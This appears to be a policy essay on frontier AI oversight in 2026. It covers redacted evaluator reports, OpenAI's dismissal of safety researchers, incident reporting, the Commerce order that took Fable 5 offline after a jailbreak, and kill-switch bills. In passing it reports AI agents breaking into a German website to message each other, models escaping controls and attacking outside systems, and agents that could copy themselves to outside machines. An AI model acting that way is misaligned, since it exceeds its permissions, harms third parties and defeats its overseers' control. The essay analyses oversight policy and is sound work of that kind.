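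Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. One unredacted measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. It rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included models from all developers. Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions include the reasons for attributing the continuing acceleration mostly to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

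The agreement did let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Without those rights, the public might have assumed the published evidence was complete. A state that relies on outside evaluators could require developers to grant them at least these rights.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends giving evaluators deep access and letting them publish reasoned conclusions, because some of the underlying information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. This argument has some merit, since publishing a technique that speeds up AI research would help careless developers as much as careful ones and could increase the risk. However, outsiders can't tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company's lead.

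Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can form their own views. Competitors could then copy safety practices they now see only in outline. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, which matters because a lenient evaluator and a rigorous one might both publish a reassuring verdict. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

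Showing the evidence to officials in confidence would avoid much of this conflict. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. The company replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). It declined to provide the unredacted report because the redacted information could speed up other developers. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify.

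Also on 4 December, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argues persuasively that a ban on publication need not prevent confidential scrutiny. Members of Parliament may not be able to interpret the data themselves, but the AI Security Institute could read it for them and advise whether it supports METR's conclusions. For now, the committee that wants to question Anthropic hasn't seen the evidence, and METR, which understands it, has no power over the company.

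Anthropic gave investors a clearer answer about the threshold. It first wrote in its filing to sell shares that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. In its amended S-1 securities filing of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Companies that mislead investors can face very expensive lawsuits, so they may be franker in a securities filing than in a report under a safety law with a $1 million penalty.

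### When staff talk to an evaluator

Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and alleged that they had mishandled sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The three dispute the allegation.

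ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It calls this a breach of trust and says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not give more detail about the violations.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He says talking to METR was his job. The researchers' open letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

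Safety researchers fired by OpenAI sent a letter to three of the company's internal oversight groups, including its Safety and Security Committee, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). The researchers warn that communications about the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company that gives evaluators access needs rules about what its staff can tell them, because a careless message could reveal a security weakness. But if employees can't tell where the limits are, they will probably say less. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct.

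SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The listed recipients do not include independent evaluators such as METR, so SB 53 gives a researcher less protection for sending a document to METR than for sending it to the Attorney General, though other laws may help in some cases.

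The EU's whistleblower rules cover breaches of the AI Act, and they protect people who go to the press in some circumstances, for instance if the authorities have failed to act. But many of the people who know most about frontier models work in California, where it's unclear how far European law could protect them.

A state could add approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients and set rules for handling the information they receive. Employees would then know in advance which disclosures were protected, and a company could still take legal action against someone who leaked its secrets to a competitor.

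### What aviation got right

Experts who favour incident reporting often point to aviation. In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood when they could safely descend and flew into a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

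A similar failure could happen today under SB 53. Cal OES may share incident reports with other parts of the state government and federal agencies, but not with other developers whose models may have the same flaw.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send confidential reports, including accounts of their own mistakes, to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes identifying details and issues alerts about hazards. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, as long as it involved no crime or accident.

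The system has collected more than two million reports, and individual alerts have led to fixes, such as corrections to confusing charts. Its overall effect on safety is harder to establish. Flying on American airlines has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment also improved. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is.

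AI now produces a steady stream of small failures, which is one of the conditions that make the system useful. The tens of thousands of agent incidents under investigation in September could reveal patterns before something worse happens. Biological attacks provide no comparable stream of near misses to study, because a developer may never learn that a user came close to making a pathogen.

Developers lack other protections that pilots have when they report to NASA. SB 53 offers no immunity to a developer that reports. Under the EU's Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it doesn't protect the company from sanctions if officials find a breach. The AI Office both receives the reports and enforces the law, and Cal OES can pass reports to the Attorney General. Anonymity also protects developers much less than pilots, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only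 half a dozen developers, and a knowledgeable reader could probably guess which developer an anonymised report describes.

Copying aviation's immunity could let a company run reckless tests and escape punishment by reporting the results. LawAI suggests a milder version in which the AI Office would treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and focus on monitoring rather than sanctioning them. Legislators could also copy aviation's limits, which exclude deliberate violations and incidents that cause serious harm.

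### Is it only paperwork?

Critics of disclosure laws say these laws make companies produce documents without making anyone safer. The critics are right if the documents leave out important events, nobody competent reads them, or the readers can't act on what they learn. This is currently true of parts of SB 53. A developer could publish a modest framework, summarise a superficial assessment and file no incident reports after its model hacked another company, all without breaking the law.

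The objection is much weaker when disclosure reaches people who can use it. OpenAI made the Hugging Face breach public in July. By the end of October, METR had published an investigation, California's Attorney General had issued a subpoena, and the European Commission had demanded further details. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the recent incidents. They knew about their own incidents and might have slowed down anyway, but outsiders could hardly have pressed them without the disclosures.

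Facilities must tell the US Chemical Safety Board within eight hours about accidental chemical releases that cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage. The Board investigates industrial accidents but cannot fine anyone. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned* describes a record 46 reports in three months. That number doesn't show whether the rule prevents accidents, but at about one report every two days, investigators can read each one and decide whether to visit the site.

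An AI regulator that asked for a report on every near miss could receive far too many for officials to study each one closely. If developers filed 30,000 a year and an official spent an hour on each, reading them would take about 17 people working full time. The regulator could instead ask for short, standardized entries that software could sort for minor failures, and a full account whenever a model escaped its controls or attacked an outside system.

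## Could the government stop a training run or withdraw a model?

Suppose officials receive a full account of a model that escaped its controls and attacked an outside system. Depending on how far along the model is, they could stop its training run, stop the developer's staff from using the finished model internally, block its release, or withdraw it from customers. Each of these needs different information and a different law, so a government may be able to do one and not the others, although politicians tend to call any of them a "kill switch".

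### Four ways to stop a model

| Act | What officials must know | What the law must cover | Time to act | What they cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training | That a run is under way, where it is and why it is dangerous | Development, before any product exists | Usually weeks or months | What the researchers have already learned |
| Stop internal use | What the developer's staff and agents are doing with the model | Use inside the company | Hours, if agents are out of control | Attacks already made and weights already stolen |
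| Block a release | How dangerous the model and its safeguards are in tests | Selling access or publishing weights | Until the launch date | Very little, if nobody outside has the model |
| Withdraw a model | How people are misusing it, or could | Models already in use | Hours or days | Downloaded weights, completed attacks, and copies that others trained on its answers |

Developers save copies of the weights throughout training, so the latest copy survives when the run stops. An order to stop training has to cover those copies too; otherwise staff could resume the run later or use the half-trained model. Officials also have to justify stopping a run that may not have harmed anyone. They could test a saved copy, but that may not show what the finished model will be able to do.

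Internal use is probably the hardest for officials to see, and a government can't stop an incident it hears about months later. In May 2026 OpenAI agents broke into a German website and turned it into a message board for each other, but the public didn't learn of this until September. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet.

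Blocking a release disrupts outsiders least, because nobody depends on the model yet. Once customers have built a model into their work, suddenly withdrawing it can disrupt uses unrelated to the danger. When Anthropic's Fable 5 went offline in June, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to check whether their sales platforms, coding tools or customer workflows relied on it.

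Withdrawing a model works only if the developer has kept the weights to itself. Officials could order the main download sites to remove an open-weight model, but anyone who already had a copy could keep running it, so the last good opportunity to stop such a model is before its release. Representative Ted Lieu, who sponsored a bill on AI shutdowns, calls this a difficult problem, and his office says the bill as currently written would not cover open-weight models.

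### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against that use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems.

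Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

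According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security but gave no specifics. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly made the government's case. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the jailbreak was serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable.

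Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws. It later reported that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, taking Fable 5 offline kept very little capability from attackers. The published technical evidence supports Anthropic's view, though most of it comes from Anthropic.

On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

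The government got commitments from Anthropic as well as a filter. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to do so, which gives the company a reason to keep these promises that it wouldn't have if they were purely voluntary.

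### Is using a model an export?

Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

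Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal provisions the letter relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement for items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for cutting off civilians in countries such as Canada. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person.

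The main legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover it.

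Commerce could answer that access to a model gives away its technology, because a foreign company can copy much of the model's ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States expressly excludes compiled programs, even though people can reverse-engineer them.

Another possible argument is that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, for instance if they contain the information needed to develop a controlled cyber tool. Rozenshtein thinks the rules arguably cover such answers, and he calls the order's legal basis plausible. But the letter restricted the models as a whole without specifying any dangerous answers. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that the legal basis is novel and uncertain. A customer with employees in Canada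 sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the order.

The objections to the procedure were broader. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not been reviewed by other agencies and did not need to be, S&P Global (2026) reports. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications, but not these letters. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing transparent rules that apply equally to everyone. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

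Some secrecy and haste are reasonable in an emergency. If Fable 5 had given attackers a new weapon, a month of consultation would have been reckless. But Commerce could have sent Anthropic the technical evidence with the letter and published its reasons a week later without delaying its response.

### What the order could and could not stop

The case is the best evidence so far on withdrawal. The US government can get a widely used model taken offline within hours, at least when the developer is American, holds the weights and obeys. It could not undo what people had done with Fable 5 during the three days before the order.

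The order was also badly matched to the danger. It covered foreigners because export law does, although an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. American users lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A developer that checked passports could have complied and still served every American, including criminals. The order also took Mythos 5 away from people using it to protect important systems, so for two weeks it may have made some cyberattacks slightly more likely to succeed.

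The evidence on whether the government could block a release is indirect, because both models were already out. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later shows that a developer may delay a release when the government asks, but not that the government could have compelled a developer that refused. Kessler told Congress, however, that companies now know his bureau has ways to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the voluntary process under the June executive order.

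Within Anthropic, the order barred foreign employees from using either model but left American staff free to use both. Rozenshtein points out that such a restriction could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The order did not restrict training, so Anthropic's American staff could have started work on a more powerful successor the same evening. An export rule is a poor tool for stopping an American company from training or using a model on its own premises.

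### Powers in Europe and China

Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission a much clearer basis for withdrawal. Where necessary and appropriate, the Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and a developer that ignores the request risks a fine. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which could produce a better remedy but takes time.

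Article 93 of the EU AI Act covers models on the EU market and does not mention stopping a training run. A developer in California could comply with a demand to withdraw a model by cutting off European customers while its own staff kept using it, which would leave people elsewhere as exposed as before. Withdrawal may also protect Europeans very little if the danger is an attack that starts outside Europe and spreads.

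Chinese officials can hold back a model's release simply by not finishing its pre-launch security assessment. Under the 2023 Interim Measures, they can also order a provider to suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious.

These rules do not cover training or internal use, but the Chinese state probably doesn't need a specific AI law to stop either, because few Chinese companies could refuse a direct instruction from senior officials. A harder problem is that officials may not know when to give one, since regulators mostly test the content of models' output. Another is that several leading Chinese developers publish their weights, which Beijing cannot recall from computers abroad.

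### What Congress is considering

As of early December 2026, three major bills in Congress would let the US government block dangerous models, but none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill's July version by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the government could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the Commerce Secretary finds in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. Trahan has since revised the bill.

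The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If officials are slow, the model stays unreleased, whereas under an emergency power like the one in FRONTIER, the developer can release it unless officials intervene in time. Requiring approval therefore protects the public better when the regulator is overloaded, but it also delays harmless models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or public use. It would also let CAISI require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources that go into them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency halting powers almost at once, but most other measures would take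 18 months to start. This delay could also be a problem for the emergency powers, because the Secretary would have them long before the evaluators who could say when to use them.

A narrower proposal, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require developers to maintain the technical means to shut a model down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. The loss-of-control trigger could allow early action. The second trigger requires deaths or damage first, so it would not help if a model's first serious incident was the catastrophe.

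Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a company that defied a shutdown order under the bill would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it could afford to pay the penalty for some time if the model was its main product. Openly defying the order would probably hurt the developer far more in other ways, and legislators could also set a higher penalty.

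Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make blocking a model harder. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and, The Next Web reported, show an imminent catastrophic risk. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or independent evaluators. It would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, users and the public, but the draft does not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

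The draft requires Commerce to persuade a court before it can issue an order. A company that lost its two best models to an unexplained letter understandably wants a judge involved, and courts do protect against officials who act arbitrarily. But if agents were copying themselves to outside machines on a Friday evening, Commerce would have to prepare a detailed case and win over a court while the copying continued. A better rule would let the Secretary act first and require a court to confirm the order within, say, ten days. If the Secretary was wrong, the company would lose ten days of sales, a much smaller loss than the one the order is meant to prevent.

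### How officials could find a training run

Officials cannot stop a training run they do not know about. A frontier run is harder to hide than most software projects because it needs an enormous number of specialised chips, which leave traces.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, of which a large training run might use 40%. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second. It would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, in about 29 days. With servers and cooling, each chip might draw around 1.4 kilowatts, so the cluster would need 140 megawatts, roughly what 100,000 American homes use on average.

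Chip sellers know who bought their chips, power companies know who uses large amounts of electricity, and cloud companies know who rents their machines. A regulator that combined these records would have a list of the places where a frontier training run could happen. It could require developers to report large runs in advance, then ask about any big cluster whose work nobody had reported. Advance notice matters because an agency that received monthly reports might not learn of a 29-day run until it had finished.

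The United States briefly had part of such a system. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second, about the speed of 100,000 H100 chips running at full capacity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Companies use large clusters both to train models and to answer customers' questions, so finding a cluster is not enough to show what it is being used for. The two uses look somewhat different from outside. Training traditionally keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while customer demand rises and falls over the day. Reinforcement learning blurs the difference, because the model also generates huge numbers of answers during training. An inspector can therefore use tracking to decide where to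 look, but someone still has to go there or examine the developer's records.

A developer could also spread a run over several smaller sites or use chips that are missing from the records. Sales records show who first bought the chips, but the chips may end up with someone else. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Tracking is most useful against a known company that builds openly, and such companies currently train most of the strongest models.

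### Why a new legal power may add little

To stop a dangerous model, officials have to notice the danger, decide in time, have the legal authority and get the developer to comply. Nobody has measured the chances of these steps, but suppose for illustration that they are 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, each given that the earlier steps succeed. The chance of stopping the model is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.32. Perfect legal authority would raise it only to 0.36, while raising the chance of a timely decision from 0.5 to 0.8 would raise it to 0.52.

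The calculation treats authority and speed as separate, but officials who are unsure of their powers may spend days consulting lawyers. If a clear statute made authority certain and also raised the chance of a timely decision from 0.5 to 0.7, the result would be about 0.50. On these assumptions, most of the statute's benefit would come from faster decisions. A law that spelled out which test results or incidents justify an order would speed up decisions more than one that only granted the power.

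The step most likely to fail differs among the four acts. For an undeclared training run, the chance of noticing it might be only 0.3, which would reduce the overall chance of success to about 0.12 if the other figures stayed the same. Reporting rules and money for inspectors would then help more than another emergency power. For a public release, everyone can see the launch, but it is difficult to judge the model before the launch date.

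In June, the government decided quickly and Anthropic complied quickly. The legal authority for the order was doubtful, but nobody stopped it in time for that to matter. How the government learned of the problem is less reassuring. Anthropic says that the US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before release, yet the finding that prompted the order came from Amazon. A government that depends on a company's business partners to report weaknesses may not hear about the next one.

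### When will a major government block a release?

The LEAP panel forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, and the median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030. The experts' figures imply a one in three chance of a restriction by 2030 if there has been none by 2028.

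The survey closed on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department's letter. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the order did not count because it came after both models were released. It said it would watch whether government action on GPT-5.6 would count. The panel might well give higher figures now.

Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to the Article 93 powers, due to take effect in August, and to Anthropic's decision to hold back an earlier Mythos model. They took that decision as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected a later restriction thought that companies would restrain themselves, so governments would not need to act, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether companies can release it.

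## Will the government use its powers, and use them for safety?

The chance that a major government blocks a model's release by 2030 depends partly on political will, which is a government's readiness to use its powers despite the drawbacks. A government that fails to stop a dangerous model may have lacked will, or it may have been willing but badly informed. People can easily reason in a circle by inferring a lack of will from the failure and then using it to explain the failure. That explanation would fit any failure, so it predicts nothing.

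### Signs that appear before a crisis

To avoid the circle, an observer has to judge will from earlier decisions and write the judgement down before the government faces the next one. Four kinds of evidence are available in advance:

- money that the government spends on testing and enforcement
- powers that it has used against a rich or well-connected firm
- deadlines that it has kept
- commitments that have survived a change of government or an industry campaign

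A decision is good evidence that a government has the will to use its powers for safety only if a government with little will would probably have avoided it. Suppose an observer thinks a government is equally likely to have strong or weak will. Funding a testing institute is popular and fairly cheap, so perhaps 90% of strong-willed governments would do it, and 70% of weak-willed ones. Seeing a government fund one should raise the observer's estimate of the chance that it has strong will from 50% to only 56%. Fining the country's most valuable AI company is difficult, so perhaps half of strong-willed governments would do it, and a tenth of weak-willed ones. Seeing a government impose that fine should raise the estimate from 50% to 83%.

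### The order that Trump dropped and then signed

On 21 May 2026 President Trump called off an executive order on testing frontier models while technology executives were travelling to the signing. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied against it. Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, reportedly feared that voluntary tests would work like a licence and that a later administration would make them compulsory. Earlier that week he had reportedly said he would not oppose the plan.

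The draft imposed no duty on developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they supported it. The president still backed away from it after a few phone calls, and so seems unlikely to accept a scheme that would burden developers.

Twelve days later he signed a revised version in private. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) found two notable differences. The Commerce Secretary gained a role in the consultations, and the government's early access fell from 90 days to 30. The industry campaign therefore shortened the testing window, though some industry officials had wanted 14 days. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had perhaps won on timing but lost overall, because practically the same document became policy.

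On 11 June, an observer would probably have rated the US government's willingness to use its powers as low. The next day, the Commerce Department issued the order that took two Anthropic models offline. The administration had given one earlier sign of this willingness in February, when it used a severe power against Anthropic in a dispute over military contracts. Kahn also reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos but did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI expanded access to GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable.

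The president risks little by acting against a company he has publicly attacked, so such action is weak evidence of how he would treat a company he favours. The delay of GPT-5.6 is somewhat better evidence, although OpenAI agreed to it.

### Brussels, London and Beijing

The EU changed the AI Act's deadlines through amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would have applied, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). In a statement published as EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Council presents the change as a step towards a more competitive Union. In Parliament, the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", while several other groups wanted the law to simplify the rules further, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green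 light to simplification of EU rules*.

The postponement is evidence that the EU will delay rules when it worries about competitiveness. But the rules for frontier developers kept their dates, so the EU's rating for political will should fall only a little. Those rules could come under similar pressure next.

Britain has spent money but has not legislated. The AI Security Institute survived the change from a Conservative to a Labour government, which is a good sign. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but in November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* found that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to halt deployment.

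*UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that ministers announced plans in October that included changes to legislation and a new incident response. But *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. The committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. That is a fair reason to expect less from a British statute, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

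Chinese regulators have a strong record of acting against powerful firms. In November 2020 they halted the share listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021 they fined its affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. In April 2026 they sanctioned three apps for missing labels, all belonging to ByteDance, one of the country's largest technology companies.

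Yet Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 with no sign of close official scrutiny. Beijing's willingness to use its powers seems to depend on the purpose. It has made large sacrifices to control finance and content, but it has not yet made a comparable sacrifice to prevent a catastrophe. Even the Ant case is ambiguous, because the halt came shortly after the company's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised regulators.

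### What voters want and what legislatures pass

Voters are not the main obstacle in the United States. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters taken on 10 and 11 June. In that poll, 65% preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models, while 22% preferred voluntary review. Mandatory safety tests before release had 71% support overall and 72% among both Democrats and Republicans. In a Future of Life Institute poll of Republican voters, which Kahn cites, 87% wanted the government to have the power to block models that threaten national security.

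The exact figures deserve some caution. The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, so the stated margin of error of 4.2 points probably understates the uncertainty. A clear majority supported federal oversight under all eight wordings, but support ranged from 59% to 78%. The finding that 86% want a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems came from an agree-or-disagree statement. People tend to agree with such statements, and this one left out how the switch would work and what it would cost.

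Legislatures have passed much less than this. Congress had enacted no frontier AI law by early December 2026, and none of the laws in California, New York and Illinois requires a government test before release. In September, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until members had passed safeguards. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) described Congress as stalling at the time.

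A poll counts how many people hold a view, but politicians also care how strongly they hold it. A voter who favours mandatory tests may still choose a candidate because of prices or immigration, while the head of a company that the tests would delay can lobby the president directly. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue, so voters' views on it may come to carry more weight. For now, such polls are better evidence that a government could act without losing votes than that it will act.

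### Does international competition erode will?

Countries face the same incentive problem as competing developers, with military advantage at stake as well as sales. If one country delays its models and its rival does not, the careful country falls behind and the world may be hardly any safer. Each government can see this, so each may wait for the other to act first, even if both would prefer to slow down together.

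Trump has made this argument repeatedly. Fortune's *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) reports that he gave the American lead over China as his reason for dropping the May order. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He called for a joint slowdown, safety standards coordinated among democracies, and negotiations with China, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump called the concerns a hoax and replied, "Whoever wins AI, wins." The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that he later rejected those calls too, despite progress at a summit with President Xi.

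The strength of this argument depends on how long a safety measure takes compared with the lead. The best closed models are four to seven months ahead of leading Chinese open-weight models on cyber tasks. If a review delayed every release by 30 days while developers kept working on their next models, the lead in released models would shrink once, by a month, or 14% to 25%. A 90-day review would shrink it by 43% to 75%. Fear of losing the lead was therefore a more serious objection to the May draft than to the order Trump signed. Neither review would shorten the lead in unreleased models, which may matter more for military power.

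Competition weakens some safety measures more than others. Protecting model weights from foreign spies preserves a lead, so a government in a race has a competitive reason to require it. Competition is more likely to weaken tests, halts and limits on training, because they take time. Even so, a country that is behind can impose them. Chinese regulators held models back for three to six months in 2023, when American companies were well ahead.

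### Can a frightening event create it?

The radio station KGOU (2026) reported that the Trump administration had been fairly opposed to talking about AI safety until a few weeks before the May draft. Then Anthropic revealed how good Mythos was at hacking. Although nobody had died, within about two months the president had signed an order on testing such models and his officials had taken two of them offline.

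The LEAP forecasts also suggest that governments may act before a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gives a 25% chance that the survey's smaller AI disaster happens by 2031, if it happens by 2050 at all. Combined with the 62% chance that it happens by 2050, this implies roughly a 15% chance by 2031, much lower than the 50% chance of a blocked release by 2030. The 15% figure is rough because it multiplies two medians, but the gap is wide.

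Even after a scare, a government may only make statements. In late November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, confirmed that a cyberattack that probably used AI tools had hit the Department for Work and Pensions. He urged nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Khan points out in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) that Burnham offered four principles but no commitment to a new law. Public attention also fades, which gives an industry campaign time to succeed.

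Competition and a scare affect a state differently depending on which it lacks, law or will.

| | As competition grows | After a frightening event |
|---|---|---|
| Strong law, weak will | Officials postpone duties, delay cases or accept weak remedies | Officials can act within days, using powers and procedures that already exist |
| Weak law, strong will | The government may keep acting, but courts can overturn its orders and a successor can drop the policy | Officials improvise with whatever power they can find, as they did with export controls in June |

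An unused law is worth more if a warning is likely to come before any catastrophe, and much less if the first serious incident is the catastrophe. Legislators can make a law depend less on the government's willingness to use it by fixing its dates in the statute, making duties apply automatically, and giving enforcement to someone ministers cannot overrule.

### When the state exempts itself

A government may be willing to use its powers, but for goals other than safety. It can also exempt government activity from its rules. The EU AI Act, for example, does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and California's SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

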